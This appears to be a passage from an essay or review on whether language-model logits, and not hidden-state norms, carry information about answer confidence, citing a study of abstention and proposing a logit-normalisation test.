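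The differences between logits have a firmer link to confidence, because they determine the softmax probabilities. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found that, under some conditions, the answer logits of models that process both images and text behave like a measure of evidence that could be used to compute the probability of being correct. When the models could decline to answer, they withheld low-confidence answers almost optimally, which raised accuracy on the remaining questions to nearly 100%. This supports using logits to measure confidence, but it doesn't show that the length of any hidden state measures confidence.

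Multiplying the logits by a constant changes confidence in any softmax model, so it can't show whether the original scale was informative. A better test would subtract the mean from each answer's logits, rescale them all to the same norm, and check whether the resulting confidence scores are worse at separating correct answers from errors. Cattelan and Silva did much the same with image classifiers, and the separation often improved. If it got worse in a language model, the differences in scale would have contained information about correctness that the pattern of the logits did not.
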